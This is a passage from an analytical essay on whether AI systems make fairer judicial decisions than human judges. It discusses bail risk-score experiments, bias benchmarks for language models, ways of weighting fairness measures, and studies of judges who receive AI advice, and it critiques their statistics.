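*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for machines, from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge there could release arrestees on a promise to return or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history.

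Random assignment again makes up for missing outcomes. Suppose each half has 1,000 arrestees, and the same unknown number in each, N, would behave well if released without bail. The judge releases 530 of these people without bail when shown the recommendations and 550 when not, so N − 530 and N − 550 people face bail needlessly. The difference is 20, whatever N is. But nobody observes what happens to people whom only a machine deciding alone would release, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for such a machine.

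Even so, the range showed that following the score in every case would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed. The same was true of following Llama 3, a 2024 language model that was given the same recorded facts and told to act as a Dane County judge. It is not clear that either would have reduced the number of risky people released. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, and it did not observe the hearings.

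The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the judges and the program at the same jailing rate, so their result measures how well each ranked defendants by risk. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. Some of the needless bail recommendations therefore came from a harsher cut-off for bail, which the county could change without changing the score.

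### Measures that move in opposite directions

A model can improve on one measure of fairness while getting worse on another. Hu and colleagues found that more inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, and more accurate models had more. These findings do not necessarily mean that a court must choose between a consistent model and an unbiased one, or between accuracy and equality.

Both findings depend heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had the fewest significant biases, the highest inconsistency and the largest errors. Across all fifteen models, the number of biases correlates at −0.62 with inconsistency and −0.70 with average error. Without LFM 40B, the correlations weaken to −0.34 and −0.42, and chance alone would produce correlations at least that strong about 24% and 14% of the time.

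The link with inconsistency could also come from the significance test. Suppose two models both add two months to the sentence when the defendant is a woman, and a tester runs 1,000 pairs of files on each. The uncertainty in the average is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired sentences and n is the number of pairs. If s is 20 months for the steadier model, its standard error is 0.63 months. The bias is 3.2 times as large and easily passes JudiFair's test, which requires about 1.64. If s is 60 months for the erratic model, the standard error is 1.9 months and the same bias fails. Women serve two extra months on average under both models, but only the steadier one goes down as biased. A tester can avoid the mistake by reporting the size of each bias with its margin of error instead of counting the significant ones.

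The link between accuracy and bias could come from the benchmark. Suppose the courts give women 20 months and men 28 when everyone deserves 24, and a model reproduces a fraction k of that gap:

measured error = 4(1 − k) months

bias = 8k months

As k rises from 0 to 1, the model seems to get more accurate but becomes more biased. If we measured its error against the deserved sentence, the error would rise from zero to four months, and accuracy and equality would no longer conflict.

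Copied prejudice can explain JudiFair's result only where the models' biases run in the same direction as the courts'. Hu and colleagues believe they usually do, but their appendix reports six models that are harsher on women and three that are more lenient. A model also could not get closer to the real sentences by reacting to the judge's savings, which the original judgments did not mention. Noise and one unusual model probably account for at least as much of the correlation as copied prejudice does.

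Some requirements of judicial fairness conflict with each other. A judge who responds to good arguments will also favour the party with the better lawyer, but ignoring arguments to avoid this would deny both parties a hearing. A fixed sentence for each type of burglary would be consistent but would ignore facts that ought to count. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot satisfy every measure of equal error at once.

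### A scorecard

Suppose a court has measured its own judges and a model on every part of judicial fairness and converted the results to scores out of 100. The numbers below are invented.

| Part | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 40 | 95 |
| Freedom from bias | 60 | 75 |
| Equal accuracy | 70 | 70 |
| Fidelity to the law | 75 | 90 |
| Fair hearing and real reasons | 80 | 45 |
| Average | 65 | 75 |

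With equal weights, the model wins by ten points. If the hearing has weight w and the other four parts share the rest equally, the model's lead is

21.25(1 − w) − 35w

which reaches zero when w is about 38%. Anyone who thinks the hearing matters more than that should prefer the judges. The conversion to scores also hides choices of value, since someone had to decide how many points a two-month bias should cost.

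Ben-Michael and colleagues reported how the comparison between judge and risk score depends on the weight given to each kind of error. For failure to appear, the Dane County judge was clearly better than the risk score if needless bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The score was not clearly better at any weight they tested, from 0.01 to 100. A court could publish its scorecard in the same way and let a legislature choose the weights.

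Another approach sets a minimum score for each part, so that a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a sham hearing. With a minimum of 50, the model fails on the hearing and the judges fail on consistency, but a court cannot dismiss all its judges. In practice, the minimum limits what may replace the judges and creates a duty to improve them, for example through sentencing guidelines.

A court could also refuse to trade one part against another and adopt the model only if it is at least as good as the judges on every part. This avoids weights, but it doesn't settle the comparison here, because the model and the judges each do better on some part. It also favours the court's existing practice. If the judges had scored 46 on the hearing, the rule would still have kept out a model that was 55 points more consistent, because it scored one point lower on the hearing.

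For sentencing, minimums seem the best of the three. Averages work well when the same person receives the gains and the losses, as when a patient accepts a side effect in return for a cure. In court, one burglar may benefit from a more consistent sentence while another goes to prison without a real hearing, and the first burglar's gain does not help the second.

### Is better than the average judge good enough?

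Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, has made the best-known case for comparing algorithms with people instead of with perfection. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein 2022) argues that algorithms avoid noise and the mental shortcuts that mislead people, although they can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs or the outcomes they predict reflect it. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein 2023) adds that they can expose biases nobody had named, such as bail judges' excessive attention to the current offence and to the defendant's mugshot. Sunstein says "the moral case for using the algorithm starts to look really strong" if it reduces both noise and bias and lives are at stake.

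The argument has force because rejecting a better decision-maker also harms people. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, judges jailed many people whom they could have released without any increase in crime. The harm to those people is just as real, though they are harder to identify than someone harmed by a machine's decision.

Sunstein's claim about noise applies better to a risk formula than to a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein also grants that algorithms do better across large populations but cannot predict with certainty what will happen in individual cases. Judges have the same limitation, so it does not favour either.

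The judges' average can also be the wrong comparison. Suppose four judges have average errors of 2, 4, 6 and 8 months, and a model has an average error of 4. Replacing all four judges with the model would lower the overall average from 5 months to 4, but it would double the error for defendants who would have had the best judge. Keeping that judge and replacing the other three would lower the average to 3.5. Similarly, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Rambachan's finding that an algorithm improved on human bail decisions when it replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. The result of replacing them everywhere depended on assumptions about policy.

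Rights-based critics object that defendants have certain rights regardless of the total number of errors. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981) that defendants have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the special moral harm of punishing an innocent person, though not to the most accurate trial money can buy. A model that made fewer mistakes overall than human judges but convicted more innocent people could violate that right.

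Another version of the objection depends on whether taking part in one's own case has value apart from the result. Hasday notes that this has long been disputed. If participation does have such value, as the UK Supreme Court suggested in Osborn's case, greater accuracy alone cannot justify a procedure in which the defendant's words have no effect.

Defenders of algorithms can reply that many human hearings are brief and perfunctory, so critics are comparing a real machine with an ideal court. This is a fair point about bail, but it is as much a reason to improve hearings as to abolish them. The two sides disagree most about a model that decides more accurately than judges but without a hearing. It is sensible to require a model to be better than the average judge before it decides cases, but this is not enough unless the comparison includes the hearing and shows which defendants would do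 worse.

### Judges who receive AI advice

Most courts say that a human will keep the final decision, so the practical question is whether advice improves human decisions. In Dane County, a risk score's recommendations hardly changed the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, and the error rate stayed the same.

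Other studies of risk scores also find small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies that found modest falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, judges relied less on a sentencing tool over time. They also departed from its advice in ways that led to longer sentences for Black offenders, so human overrides can reintroduce a disparity that was absent from the tool's advice.

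A language model can give a judge an argument or point to a document, whereas a risk score is only a number. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a model on default judgments, in which a court rules for the claimant because the defendant never responded. They first audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles that had ended this way. Four per cent had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% should have led to a smaller award. They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the relevant pages. On the requirements that took the most searching, it reduced users' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

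These gains are much larger than any in the bail studies, probably because people can more easily check the work. A reviewer can open the cited page and see whether the creditor proved the debt, but can't confirm from a file that a defendant has a 40% chance of fleeing. The assistant also helps a party who is absent and has no lawyer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes advice to New York judges that they may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should check its output independently. That advice is easiest to follow when the output is a set of claims a judge can look up.

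The parties may need to check the model's advice too. Arbel and Hoffman compare a judge who privately consults a model about a contract to one who commissions an expert report that nobody can cross-examine. They propose that the judge either tell the parties in advance which model, version, prompt and settings the court will use, or appoint a neutral expert.

Another experiment tested whether warning people about an AI's bias makes their own decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or refuse parole. The candidates came from the COMPAS data, which the researchers altered so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart that appeared to show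 the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations were simulated and were right exactly half the time, and the charts were randomly generated.

Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. But the gap in their accuracy between Black and white candidates shrank, as did the gap between men and women, and Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts had made people fairer. They measured the size of each participant's gap but ignored its direction, so chance produces a gap even for someone with no bias, and the gap is larger when there are fewer decisions. The last row of the table gives the average gap for unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

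| Average gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With advice (16) | With advice and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| From chance alone | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

Chance could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no such problem, but these figures suggest there was one. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have settled whether chance was responsible.

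The experiment is more informative about how people treat bad advice. Participants agreed with the recommendations 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it. If they had ignored the recommendations, they would have agreed about half the time, so they gave some weight to advice that was no better than chance.
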